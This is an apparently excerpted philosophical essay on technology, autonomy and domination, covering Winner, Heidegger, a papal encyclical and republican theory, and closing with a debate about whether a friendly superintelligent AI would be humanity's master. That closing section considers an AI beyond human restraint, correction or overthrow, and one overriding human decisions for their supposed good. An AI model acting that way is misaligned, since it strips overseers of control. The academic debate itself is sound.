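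His best example is much more ordinary. The College Board's entrance tests for American universities were multiple-choice because a computer had to score them, and many school-leavers spent much of their final year practising for them. The tests did not measure writing. An official of the testing organisation reported that teachers would not require students to write unless the board did, though no one had decided that writing was unimportant. The board added an essay in 2005, but Les Perelman, who taught writing at MIT, looked at a small sample of marked essays and found that the longer ones nearly always scored higher, so students could adapt to the essay too.

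Reverse adaptation isn't automatically bad, and Winner doesn't claim it is. A child who takes up the piano because there is one in the house has fitted an end to an available means, and no one should object. Reverse adaptation raises a concern about autonomy when other people have planned the adjustment, or when the people who adjusted can no longer reconsider whether they want the result. In discussing advertising, Winner refuses to call the desire for an automatic garage door "false", because the person really has it. He says it is not autonomous, since the person wants the door largely because a supplier needed them to. He admits that every society shapes what its members want, so the difference is one of degree. That seems right, but it doesn't make the line between influence and manipulation much clearer.

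### People as a resource on call

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, first a lecture in 1953, Martin Heidegger writes about how things look to people who live with modern technology, and says little about incentives or organisations. He accepts that technology is a means to human ends, but thinks this description misses what matters most. In his view, technology is also a way of "revealing", which roughly means that it affects what people take things to be.

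Heidegger argues that modern technology "challenges" nature to supply energy that people can extract, store and distribute, whereas an old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores nothing. His example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine, which turns the river into a supplier of water power. The wooden bridge that had joined the two banks for centuries left the river as it was. He grants that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, but only as something for the holiday industry to send tour groups to inspect. He calls things in this condition "standing-reserve", meaning stock kept on call for further use, and he calls the outlook that treats them this way "enframing".

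Heidegger thinks people also come to be treated as resources, and he points to talk of "human resources" and of the supply of patients for a clinic. He describes a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather did but now serves the demand for cellulose, which is needed to make paper for newspapers that supply the public with opinions. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) adds the example of people who take a holiday to "recharge" so that they can be more productive when they get back.

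This resembles Kant's objection to using people merely as means, and "merely" matters here too. A hospital has to forecast how many patients it will get so that it has enough beds. The forecast treats patients as a quantity, but the hospital can still listen to each of them. Heidegger himself says that human beings never become mere standing-reserve, because they take part in the ordering. The danger, for him, is that they come to the brink of seeing themselves that way. He also denies that technology is a fate that compels anyone, so people who cite him to argue that nothing can be done have misread him. He proposes a freer relationship to technology, which begins with noticing how it affects one's outlook, but this is hard to turn into policy.

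His level of abstraction is a more serious problem. In an earlier version of the lecture, from 1949, he called mechanised agriculture "in essence" the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. A theory that treats the two as essentially the same misses what was wrong with the gas chambers, and it is unlikely to help anyone tell a tolerable use of AI from an intolerable one.

### The Pope's version

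The most prominent recent statement of the view is Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). Leo signed it on 15 May 2026 and it was released on 25 May, according to Catholic World Report's *Full Text of Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). Chapter Three takes up what his predecessor Francis called the technocratic paradigm, a tendency to let efficiency, control and profit alone shape personal, social and economic decisions. Leo argues that when technology becomes the standard for judging everything, it begins to determine what matters and what people may discard. He says it reduces human beings to cogs and leads people to see themselves as projects to optimise.

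Ellul could have written much of that, but Leo does not share his pessimism. Leo says in the introduction that technology is not inherently evil, though he also says it is never neutral in practice, because it takes on the character of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it. This is compatible with the idea that one outlook has taken hold of nearly everyone, but the two ideas point to different remedies. If a system is bad because of the people who built and paid for it, others could build a better one, unless nearly everyone shares the same outlook, in which case the replacements will probably want the same things. Leo asks for legal and political changes as well as a change of heart, which is at least consistent with believing both ideas.

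Leo's strongest passages are about responsibility. He argues that giving an algorithm the power to select who is worthy, when no one is responsible for the judgement, lets it redefine what is possible for human beings. The result is also hard to challenge because it looks objective. If designers build a system that excludes people without appeal, its criteria already contradict human dignity, so nobody can defend it as a neutral tool that only needs good users. Leo therefore wants someone at every stage to be responsible for justifying the decision, monitoring it and repairing the harm. He applies the same reasoning to "alignment", the effort to make AI act on human values, and says a more moral AI is not enough if a few people decide what its morality is.

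Most of this does not depend on Christian belief. Readers who don't share that belief may doubt that eliminating all suffering would end love and desire. They may also object to the suspicion of anyone who hopes to improve on human limits, since a person can want a better memory without thinking less of people who forget things.

### Could the designs have been different?

Leo complains that advocates of rapid adoption present change as necessary and inevitable. Critics of Heidegger and Ellul say that both men, though they warned about technology, presented its advance in much the same way. In *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991), the philosopher Andrew Feenberg rejects both instrumental theories, in which tools are neutral, and substantive theories like Heidegger's and Ellul's, in which technology has a character of its own that overrides other values. He argues that designs embody the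 values of particular people, and that over time these values become technical standards that look like necessities. He calls such a standard a technical code.

In his later writings he illustrates this with steamboat boilers. Accidents killed or injured more than 5,000 people on American steamboats between 1816, when regulations were first proposed, and 1852, when Congress imposed effective ones. Owners had resisted thicker walls and safety valves because of the expense. Nobody now thinks of a boiler's safety as an ethical extra that makes an efficient boiler more expensive. The example seriously weakens Ellul's argument, since it shows that "the most efficient method" has no definite meaning until somebody decides what counts as a cost, and a legislature can change what counts.

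Social constructivists make a similar case from the history of inventions. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984) studied the bicycle of the 1870s, which had a huge front wheel. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and daring, while many women and older men thought it was dangerous. The low-wheeled bicycle that replaced it looks like the obvious design only in retrospect. David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) describes two ways American engineers could automate machine tools after the Second World War. One recorded a skilled machinist's movements and played them back, and the other had programmers write the instructions in an office. The Air Force and large manufacturers backed the second. Noble argues that they did so partly because it took control away from the shop floor, and that the first would have suited many jobs.

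These histories refute the claim that technology can develop in only one way. They count less against Weber, Arendt and Winner, who can accept that people had choices when a system was new. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is young but do not yet know what harm it will do, and that by the time they know, too much depends on it for change to be easy. Winner later objected that constructivists study the groups that had a say in a design, although most of the people who have to live with the result had none.

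Users sometimes gain a say in a technology without being given one. In the 1980s, the French telephone service gave households Minitel terminals for looking up information, and people turned them into a messaging network, much of it for flirting. Feenberg has good reason to like this example, but it depended on a system flexible enough for users to repurpose, and a benefits form gives claimants little room to do that.

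Believing that technological change is inevitable can help make it so. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. For example, a minister who thinks automated administration is inevitable will put little effort into setting up ways to appeal its decisions.

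### Claims that are hard to test

Ellul thinks that people only ever register which technique is best. In a passage that Winner quotes, he says that an engineer who gives up a highly efficient method has merely found another point of view from which it is less efficient. By that reasoning, no choice could ever count as a counterexample. Heidegger protects his view in a similar way. His forester serves the lumber industry "whether he knows it or not", and people who contradict the prevailing way of revealing things are still responding to it. This may not matter much for Heidegger's purposes, since he was interpreting modern life and not forecasting it, but it means that no one can cite him as evidence that AI will have any particular effect.

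Winner, to his credit, makes his account easier to test against the facts. He suggests that someone could work out how much of the American federal budget, or of consumer spending, fits his account and how much fits the ordinary view that people choose their ends and use tools to reach them. But he says that such tests are not his present purpose.

He hypothesises that if society thinks a system is important, and the system needs a new purpose to survive, that purpose will get support whatever its real value. A rough check against his own examples shows that organisations do look for new missions but don't always get them. NASA got its shuttle, but its share of federal spending fell from over 4% in 1966 to about 1% a decade later. The supersonic airliner is also on his list, and Congress had stopped paying for it in 1971.

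It is also unclear how much this tendency depends on technology. The American charity that raised money against polio turned to birth defects in 1958, once there was a vaccine, although it had no expensive technical system to keep in use. Advanced technology might make the tendency worse, because expensive systems are harder to shut down and outsiders cannot easily check what the experts tell them. This is a sensible hypothesis, and researchers could test it on AI by comparing benefit offices that adopt automated scoring with similar offices that do not, to see whether staff start to neglect the kinds of need that the software cannot score.

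### Equal incomes and unequal ownership

The equal-shares case does not specify who owns the systems. Some of these mechanisms would weaken if ownership were equal too. The employers Noble describes wanted control of the shop floor partly because their interests and the machinists' were opposed. Much of the advertising Winner describes exists because somebody profits from the sale. Leo's complaint about the few companies that control data, computing power and the rules of visibility is largely about concentrated ownership.

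Weber's mechanism would survive equal ownership, and would get stronger if he was right about socialism. Arendt's requires only that people have nobody to argue with, which is possible even among people with equal wealth and equal shares. Ellul's might weaken. Fear of losing to a competitor is the most plausible reason anyone would always have to pick the most efficient method, and a society with one public owner would have less of that fear at home. It could still face pressure from abroad, and Leo describes the current race for more powerful algorithms as a contest for geopolitical as well as commercial dominance. The outlook Heidegger describes, if it exists, would not depend on who holds the shares, although the forester in his own example is directed by profit-making in the lumber industry.

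Reverse adaptation doesn't require private owners either. NASA is a public agency and the College Board is a non-profit, and Winner says the best examples of organisations writing their own rules come from public agencies such as the Army Corps of Engineers. The Soviet humour magazine *Krokodil* once printed a cartoon of a factory that made a single gigantic nail to meet a target planners had set by weight.

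Winner also distinguishes using a technology from "utilizing" it. People who use a tool choose the purpose and the means and judge the result, while people who utilize a system only enjoy what it produces. Sharing the benefits equally would let everyone enjoy them, but without a say in these decisions. Equal ownership might add a vote, but it would be one vote among millions, on thousands of systems that few people have time to understand, so whoever runs the systems would still make most of the decisions.

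## Can people be dominated when no one dominates them?

If whoever runs the AI systems makes most of the decisions, republican political theorists would say that everyone else is dominated, even if they receive a large share of the income. Domination here means subjection to a power that one does not control. But most of these theorists also hold that only an agent, meaning a person or an organised group, can dominate. If the people who run the systems merely do what the systems require, it is not obvious that anyone is dominating the rest.

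### The kindly slave master

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997). Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, takes it as her starting point. One person has dominating power over another to the extent that they meet three conditions:

1. They are able to interfere with the other person.
2. They can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference would affect certain choices that are open to the other person.

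In *Domination and Subordination*, a seminar draft, Pettit (2026) defines interference as removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these. He calls a power arbitrary if nothing checks it, whether or not its holder uses it badly. For Pettit, the choices that matter most are the basic liberties, such as speaking one's mind, moving house or making contracts.

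The usual example is a slave whose kindly master never gives an order. Republicans consider him unfree because everything he does depends on the master's continuing goodwill, and he has good reason to keep the master happy. He would count as free if freedom only meant that nobody interferes. Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye, with no good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. An employee fails this test, however large her salary, if her boss could sack her for a political remark, even if he never would.

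The dominator has to be an agent because domination is a fault in how people relate to one another. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) explains that this distinguishes domination from the effects of nature and chance. A flood can cut off a village, but the villagers have no reason to flatter it. By the same reasoning, a capitalist system can pressure people's choices without dominating them. Frank Lovett, another republican, imagines an island whose few slave masters repent and leave. The former slaves may still be malnourished, but Lovett thinks nobody dominates them anymore.

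Pettit also requires dominators to know about their power. Gädeke mentions a man in a park who does not realise he has a gun in his bag. On Pettit's account, he dominates nobody. Neither scheduling software nor a market knows that it has power over anyone, so the definition seems to exclude both.

### A pace that nobody chose

Six people own a packing firm together and share its profit equally. They adopt a program that sets the required pace each Monday at the average speed of the faster half of the members the week before. Anyone who falls short loses their choice of shifts. In the first week, with no requirement yet, the six pack 52, 56, 60, 64, 66 and 68 parcels an hour. The fastest three average 66, so that becomes the required pace for week 2. Everyone's speed varies from hour to hour, so from then on each member aims for two parcels above the requirement.

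| Week | Required pace (parcels an hour) | Members' actual speeds | Average of the faster three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | 52 to 68 | 66 |
| 2 | 66 | 68 | 68 |
| 3 | 68 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 70 | 72 | 72 |
| 5 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| 6 | 74 | 76 | 76 |

By week 3 everyone is working faster than the fastest member did at the start. By week 6 the slowest has gone from 52 parcels an hour to 76, an increase of 46%. The pace keeps rising because of the safety margin, which raises the requirement by two every week until people reach their physical limits. If every member worked at exactly the required speed, the requirement would stay at 66.

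None of the six wanted this, and none of them can stop it by slowing down alone, because the program counts only the three fastest. If three members dropped to 60 together in week 6, the next requirement would still be 76. Four would have to slow down to lower it, and all four would lose their choice of shifts.

Who dominates them, if anyone, depends on whether they can get rid of the rule. If they can vote it out at Friday's meeting, they control it, and it is no more dominating than a law they made for themselves. If they rent the program from a supplier who alone can change the formula, the supplier has a power over them that they do not control. The case is hardest when they are free to vote the rule out, but every competing firm uses the same program and a slower firm would lose its contracts.

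The program itself might be the one that dominates. In the 2026 draft, Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. Some agents make new plans as they go, and others only choose among ready-made ones, like a team of lifesavers with one drill for rip currents and another for cramp. Pettit has groups of people in mind, but a program that measures speeds and resets a target comes fairly close to the second kind. It would still fail his requirement of awareness. Sparks and Jayaram deny that automated systems are agents, except for highly advanced AI with something like a will, which they thought a remote prospect in 2022. The philosopher Robert Sparrow takes that prospect seriously enough to argue that a superintelligent AI would be a master.

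### Looking for the people behind the program

Perhaps someone always holds the power, and the algorithm only makes them harder to see. Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, take roughly this view of ride-hailing and food delivery. They define algorithmic domination as being subject to a dominating power whose operations an algorithm directly determines, at least in part. "Directly" means that the algorithm gives instructions without a person interpreting them first. In their account, the dominators are the owners and managers, acting as a group.

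Muldoon and Raekstad's examples show how software adds to what a boss could already do. According to a study they cite, Uber told drivers a passenger's average rating but not the destination, so drivers could not sensibly decide whether to take the job. Delivery apps change the pay for each job from moment to moment, which lets a company influence when people log on and what they do while working. Software does not get tired as a human supervisor does, and workers who can sometimes bargain with a supervisor cannot bargain with an app that only sends instructions. Even if a system needed almost no human intervention, Muldoon and Raekstad would still trace the power to the bosses, who chose to install it and keep using it.

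This is convincing about Uber, but a case Muldoon and Raekstad borrow from the political theorist Gwilym David Blunt is more difficult. A legislator sets up a regime of automata that control the population, and dies soon afterwards. Muldoon and Raekstad count this as algorithmic domination, but they leave open whether, in general, only agents can dominate. They can hardly trace the power to people who go on using the system, because the only person who chose it is dead.

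Muldoon and Raekstad also discuss platform co-operatives such as CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery co-operatives. Workers in these firms own the business, share the profits equally and can decide together what counts as an acceptable delivery time. Muldoon and Raekstad think this could make the software non-dominating. In the packing firm example, the members have equal profits in all three versions but securely control the rule in only one, which suggests that the say over delivery times matters more than the equal profits.

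Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, looks beyond platforms to AI in healthcare, finance, the courts and public administration. People depend on these services to exercise their basic liberties. For example, someone who does not get the treatment they need may be unable to find a job. Maas argues that these AI systems hold arbitrary power, partly because their workings are too opaque for anyone to hold them to account. Better explanations would not be enough, since a dictator who explains when and why he will interfere is still a dictator. Inviting the public to help design the systems would not be enough either, unless the law forces developers to act on what people tell them. Maas traces the problem to the law and wider social structures.

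Maas defines domination as a relation between two agents but attributes the power to AI systems "including their developers and deployers", so it is unclear who dominates. If the developers and deployers do, Maas gives much the same answer as Muldoon and Raekstad, in a higher-stakes setting. If the system does, Maas needs a different definition. The practical proposal works either way, because people need a legally enforceable say in both cases.

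### Structures that dominate

Pettit believes that a mugger who points a gun at someone in a park dominates the victim, but Gädeke disagrees. The mugger's power is a passing opportunity, whereas the power that husbands once had over their wives came from marriage law and lasted as long as the marriage. She argues that domination always depends on norms and practices that systematically empower some people and disempower others. In a society that excuses sexual harassment, any man has power over any woman he meets, whether or not he uses it. Gädeke calls this interpersonal domination. She uses the term "systemic domination" for the disempowerment that people suffer beyond their relation to any particular dominator, which does not require an identifiable dominator.

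Her account is less helpful with the packing firm, although it seems made for impersonal processes. The pace rule puts the same pressure on all six members and raises none above the others. If the slowest member is also the oldest, and the others have come to treat slowness as laziness, she might have a complaint, but it would be about unequal standing. Gädeke's kind of domination requires some people to have power over others, which no one has in Arendt's tyranny without a tyrant, where everyone is equally powerless.

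Other republicans who look for domination in economic structures have a similar difficulty. Alex Gourevitch argues that a Roman slave had many masters, because other citizens upheld the institution that kept him a slave. In the same way, workers who own no productive property have to work for some employer, even though they can leave any one of them. Michael Thompson adds that a dominant group can shape what everyone else regards as normal.

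These arguments apply well to the large digital platforms. The option of leaving a platform means little to someone whose friends and customers are all on it, and a click on "accept" is weak evidence of consent. But in each case some group owns the property or shapes the norms to its own advantage. Equal ownership would remove that group, and it is unclear how much of the domination would remain.

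The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that people can resent the individuals who dominate them, as well as institutions that dominate them or make domination possible. Resenting an institution makes more sense if someone is responsible for keeping it as it is.

### Competition without a master

Two Marxist writers offer a theory of domination that doesn't require anyone to benefit from it. Moishe Postone argued in *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993) that people in capitalist societies live under a compulsion that they create together and nobody directs. He uses an example from *Capital*. When power looms halved the labour needed to weave a given amount of yarn into cloth, hand-loom weavers still took as long as before, but the product of an hour's work fell to half its former value. This put pressure on them without anyone giving an order. Once every mill had power looms,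 the new speed became normal, the early adopters lost their advantage, and mills began looking for the next improvement. Postone calls this a treadmill. The packing firm is a small version of it, because each week's safety margin becomes the next week's minimum.

Postone complained that most socialists had criticised private property and the market, which concern the distribution of what industry makes, but had largely accepted industrial labour itself. His theory therefore directly addresses what would still be wrong after a fair distribution. But it assumes that people must work to make a living, so a secure income for everyone would weaken the compulsion on each person.

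The title of *Mute Compulsion* (2023), by the Danish philosopher Søren Mau, comes from Marx's description of how economic relations keep workers in line. Mau argues that economic power, unlike violence and persuasion, acts on people indirectly, through the conditions in which they have to make a living, and that competition puts owners under it too. This fits the version of the packing firm in which all the competitors use the same program. The members can scrap the rule whenever they like, but they will then lose their contracts. Marx wrote that workers in a co-operative factory become their own capitalist.

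Whether to call this domination is partly a question of words. A market, unlike a flood, consists entirely of what people do, and people could organise it differently, which supports Postone and Mau. In Pettit's favour, a customer who picks the cheaper packing firm has no power to interfere with the members at will, and the members have no reason to defer to any particular customer. "Compulsion" is probably the better word, since the members don't depend on a master's goodwill. They still have fewer real options than they seem to, so they have lost some autonomy even if nobody has dominated them.

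### The case for rules without a will

Sparks and Jayaram accept that only agents can dominate, and use the point to argue for more automation in government. They use "rule by automation" to mean replacing officials' discretion with an automated process, from red-light cameras to decisions about bail.

The argument starts with the rule of law. Republicans value it because it makes officials follow rules instead of doing as they please. But someone has to decide whether a vague rule fits a case, and citizens then depend on another person's will again. For example, American police may search someone on "reasonable suspicion". Even if citizens chose that standard democratically and can appeal against a search, other authorities will often defer to the officer's judgement.

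Pettit thinks officials' discretion is acceptable if people can contest decisions and have good grounds to trust the officials, and if citizens have equal influence over the laws and the laws rest on reasons everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram reply that these conditions are hard to meet, especially trust. They also suspect that anyone who has been through an unwanted search will feel at the officer's mercy even if the conditions are met.

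A program would leave no room for an official to impose his own will. It has no will or intentions of its own, so it cannot dominate anybody. It applies the same rule in every case, and if the rule is public, people can plan their lives around it. Nobody's fate depends on an official's mood or on having been polite to him. The same argument applies to a foreman who gives his friends the easy shifts, so even the packing firm's program may be better than what came before.

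An obvious objection is that somebody writes the program. A minister who could not order the police to harass a district might get the same result by choosing what the program treats as suspicious. Sparks and Jayaram answer that even a bad general rule, fixed in advance, is better than dependence on favour, because people know where they stand. But they do not rest their case on that. They also set conditions on the system:

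- The people's representatives, or someone to whom they delegate the authority, put it in place.
- Citizens can contest its decisions, before a person or before another automated system.
- It gives weight only to factors that everyone can accept.

A bank's loan program would fail the test if nobody elected the people behind it, customers could not challenge it, and it served only the bankers' interests. The managed society would also fail, because its people cannot question decisions or change the systems. Sparks and Jayaram are in effect defending a different society, which could be just as automated but would be much more democratic.

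The condition about contesting decisions is awkward for them because, as they admit, an appeal to a human official brings discretion back. They suggest that this may be a reason to automate appeals too. But if appeals were automated, nobody might notice a case that the rule-makers did not foresee.

They argue that automation would also help if domination is really about status, as Gädeke's view suggests. A program may misinterpret a rule, but never in bad faith, and nobody ranks below a program. They cite the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who writes favourably of laws inherited from earlier generations because the dead cannot be anyone's social superiors. Blunt's legislator is also dead, but his regime is a nightmare, presumably because the living cannot repeal his laws as they can other inherited laws.

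Sparks and Jayaram also have doubts about their own conclusion. They expect most people to feel uneasy about a machine sending them to prison, even if the sentence were perfectly just. One reason they suggest is that a judge and a defendant could change places, while a machine and a defendant could not. But most judges will never stand trial, and the possibility of a swap is not enough. A society that picked its lifelong rulers at random in childhood would not be democratic, even though anyone could have been chosen.

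Sparks and Jayaram's own explanation is that people can blame a judge, and the judge can feel it. Officials and citizens judge each other, which makes each side somewhat vulnerable to the other. People can criticise a program, but it makes no sense to resent it. They could blame its designer, who may say, sometimes truthfully, that nobody could have foreseen the result. Sparks and Jayaram compare this to a marriage in which the couple share every decision fairly but neither is open to the other's reproach. They are unsure how far the comparison holds, since a society is not much like a marriage and being able to complain might be enough. Bureaucracies already deprive people of this relationship to some extent, because there is no point in blaming a clerk who has no discretion.

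### Subordination to other people

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny argues that republicans have misidentified what people object to. As Pettit describes Kolodny's view, everyone has a claim against being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy, which Kolodny calls subordination. It can come from the other person's power over the subordinated person, greater power over third parties, or greater unearned regard. The parties must also register it in some way, for example because the stronger one welcomes the power or the weaker one submits to it. These differences are less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, when something tempers them, for instance if they are brief or easy to escape.

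On this view, only a person can be someone's superior. Kolodny thinks it is a kind of category mistake to rank an individual below a collective body, and ranking someone below a piece of software would be at least as odd. A state can still subordinate its citizens to its officials, because the officials are people. Whether people are subordinated through an automated system therefore depends on who decides what it does, and whether those people have more influence than everyone else. The packing firm avoids this problem if each member has one vote.

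The managed society might not have a superior either, if nobody can change its systems. Sparks and Jayaram report that Kolodny regards a lottery as giving people equal influence, because none of them has any. By that standard, the people of the managed society would be equals. Kolodny could still object to their situation, since he accepts that subjection to an alien power may be bad in itself, but he could not object that it makes them inferior to anyone.

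Pettit replies that Kolodny's complaint, subordination, depends too much on attitudes. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If Torvald were entirely well-meaning and regretted having that power, Kolodny's complaint would disappear, but Nora would still be at his mercy. Pettit thinks she needs a change in the law. His reasoning also applies to a benefits office with considerate staff and software that no claimant can challenge. Pettit counts organised groups as agents, so the agency can dominate claimants even if none of its employees feels superior to them.

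Kolodny objects that if any group can dominate, nobody can ever escape domination, since other people might always join forces against them. Pettit answers by distinguishing a power that an existing agent has from a power that some agent might come to have. People who could form a hostile group, but have not, do not yet dominate anyone. He borrows an example from Lovett to show how people can control something together without having a general power over others. Drivers collectively avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they have no plan for collectively attacking cyclists. Similarly, the packing firm's members push the pace up together, but without a shared plan to do so, and they could not turn the process against one member at will. As a group, then, they do not dominate their slowest colleague, unless the majority can also use its votes to single her out.

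Under either theory, a system that nobody can control has no culprit. Kolodny's theory requires a superior person, and Pettit's requires an agent who knows about the power. But Pettit thinks people can have a complaint even when no one has wronged them. For example, a new technology might make people's hard-earned skills worthless without anyone intending it. They can complain to the state without blaming anyone, because the state can fix the problem even if it did nothing to cause it. In the managed society, automated systems also do the governing and nobody can change them, so people would have no one to complain to.

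## Would a benevolent superintelligent AI still be a master?

If an AI were superintelligent, it would be clearer who was dominating people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Such a system would probably have goals and know how much power it had, which is what Pettit requires of a dominator. Even if it also wished people well, provided for them generously and seldom interfered, republicans would say it was still a master, just as a kindly slave owner is. That argument applies less clearly to an AI, because its goodwill might be far more reliable than any slave owner's.

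### The pets of a kind owner

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told *Life* magazine that if computers got control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Some people find the idea attractive. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, as saying that people want to be "the family pet".

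Many researchers who worry about superintelligence try to work out how to make it friendly, meaning well disposed towards people. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that even their success would be a disaster. He thinks a friendly AI would leave people enslaved because it would still have the power to interfere in their choices, even if it never used that power.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would still be a master, just as a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Its power might not seem arbitrary, since it would interfere only when that was in people's interests. But power held over people for their own good leaves them free only if they can effectively contest it when they think it is not serving them.

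The AI might therefore ask people what they want, listen to their debates and carry out what they decide. Sparrow concedes that this has some merit, but argues that a government has to do more than listen. If it fails to convince citizens that it is using its power properly, something must be able to stop it, and the ultimate check is their ability to overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that such an AI could defeat any attempt to limit its power, which is why its friendliness matters so much to them. If they are right, the AI would step down after losing a vote only if it wanted to.

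Even if an AI's makers could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone, Sparrow holds that people would still be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it did want to. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. People would remain free if the AI *could not* act against human interests, presumably because its design made it incapable of wanting to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and he is not sure that something with such limits would count as an agent. Fixed motives could also become dangerous if human interests changed and the AI's idea of them did not.

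Sparrow also applies Pettit's eyeball test, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye, and thinks nobody could pass it with a superintelligence. He expects that people would try to please it, much as dogs and cats please their owners, and would struggle to make plans while worrying about its reaction. This is the weakest part of his case. Courtiers flatter a king because it sometimes works, but if an AI's goodwill really were fixed, and people knew it, they would gain nothing by flattery and have little to fear.

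The main argument depends heavily on the assumption that superior intelligence brings irresistible power. Sparrow adopts this assumption from the writers he criticises and calls it an article of faith among them. But a prisoner can be cleverer than all the guards and still be unable to leave. Whether a superintelligent AI would be in the prisoner's position depends on what its makers connect it to and how much people come to rely on it.

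Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* reverses Minsky's picture. It argues that the AI is the domesticated animal, because humans decide which AI systems companies develop and release, and they select for friendliness. This is a reasonable description of how companies choose their products, but it does not answer Sparrow's argument. The owner of a powerful animal bred to be gentle still needs to be able to restrain or replace it in case it stops being gentle, and Sparrow is discussing an AI that people can no longer restrain or replace.

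### Would it be bad for God to exist?

Luck's reply to Sparrow begins by setting out the argument as premises:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. If they should not want anything to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.

The argument concludes that people should not want such an AI. Luck then replaces the AI with God in the third premise. His argument applies to any being with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the AI, regardless of religion, even if that being could intervene in the world but never does.

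Sparrow's reasons seem to apply to God too. God's goodness would not give people control over what God does. God might consult them before sending a flood, but they could not overthrow God if they disliked the decision, and they could hardly look God in the eye as an equal. A perfectly good being is also unable to want anything immoral, yet few people conclude that God is not an agent. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. Anyone who would welcome God's existence, whether or not they believe in it, must reject one of the argument's premises.

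Some people will accept the conclusion. The anarchist Mikhail Bakunin wrote that if God existed, it would be necessary to abolish him. For everyone else, the comparison shows that power without accountability is tolerable when goodness is certain. But God, as Luck conceives of him, is good by definition, whereas an AI's goodness would depend on whether its engineers had succeeded. People might therefore welcome God and still refuse to build an AI that they could not correct if its engineers had made a mistake.

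Luck himself rejects the first premise as it stands. He imagines two futures in which humanity uses a friendly AI to live in endless luxury, becomes corrupt, and decides to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In one, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can do so, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though its AI dominates humanity. He concludes that people should want freedom, but not so much that nothing could ever dominate them "for the right reasons". Under what he calls optimal freedom, the right kind of AI would leave people as much freedom as it could while keeping the power to interfere when that was the right thing to do.

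Luck does not think that preventing a wrong always justifies interfering. He thinks no one should stop a parent who scolds a child slightly too harshly, but someone should stop a parent who burns the child with a cigarette. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that children would not get adequate care and intimacy if their parents had no power to dominate them, and that parents should use the least dominating arrangement they can.

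The alien example shows that humanity's freedom can be worth less than other beings' lives. The example requires a power outside human control, because everyone who could have controlled that power has become corrupt. But it does not follow that nobody should control it. The aliens have a good claim to a say in controlling it, since they are the ones in danger. The comparison with parents is even weaker, because children grow up and leave. Luck denies that he is comparing humanity to children who cannot govern themselves, and says only that both cases show domination can be permissible.

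Luck and Sparrow agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Luck accepts that a friendly AI would reduce people's freedom, and he is not confident that anyone could build the right kind. Sparrow concedes that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pet, but thinks they should see the prospect as a threat rather than a promise. They mainly disagree about how much the loss of freedom matters, which depends on what freedom is for.

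### The extra lion

Someone might object to a superior AI even if they don't mind its power. *Amputation of Destiny* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Its human citizens have everything they want and live for about four hundred years in perfect health. Artificial superintelligences called Minds run the ships and large settlements. According to Banks, the only desire the Culture could not satisfy from within itself was the urge not to feel useless.

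Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children help to defeat a witch, but Aslan musters the armies and does the real work, so the children are "just along for the ride". Yudkowsky thinks the story would be better without the lion. The Minds sometimes manipulate people, but laws against this would not meet his objection. He asks whether readers would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds to take over the role of main character. If someone replies that the wealth would be impossible without the Minds, he says this makes them a necessary evil.

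The citizens try to justify their comfortable lives by helping less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky doubts this can work, since a Mind could help them better and faster. He wants either to keep superintelligences off the "playing field" that people live on, or to give human-level minds a different emotional makeup. He hopes people will grow into Minds themselves at a pace that suits them, and does not want a permanent ban on greater intelligence.

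Yudkowsky would accept a very powerful AI at the start if it were not conscious and left people to make their own future. Sparrow's objection would still apply, because an AI could overrule people without being conscious.

Most people are not main characters now, and many of them live well. A good village chess player can enjoy the game even though a grandmaster would win every time. The complaint is more persuasive about humanity as a whole, which now has nobody above it deciding its future. But one of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that if people can grow into Minds, somebody will want to do it immediately, and everyone else will then have a superior anyway. Another reader thought that the Culture needs its Minds to protect it from people who seek glory by conquest.

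### Does it cost anything to defer to a better judge?

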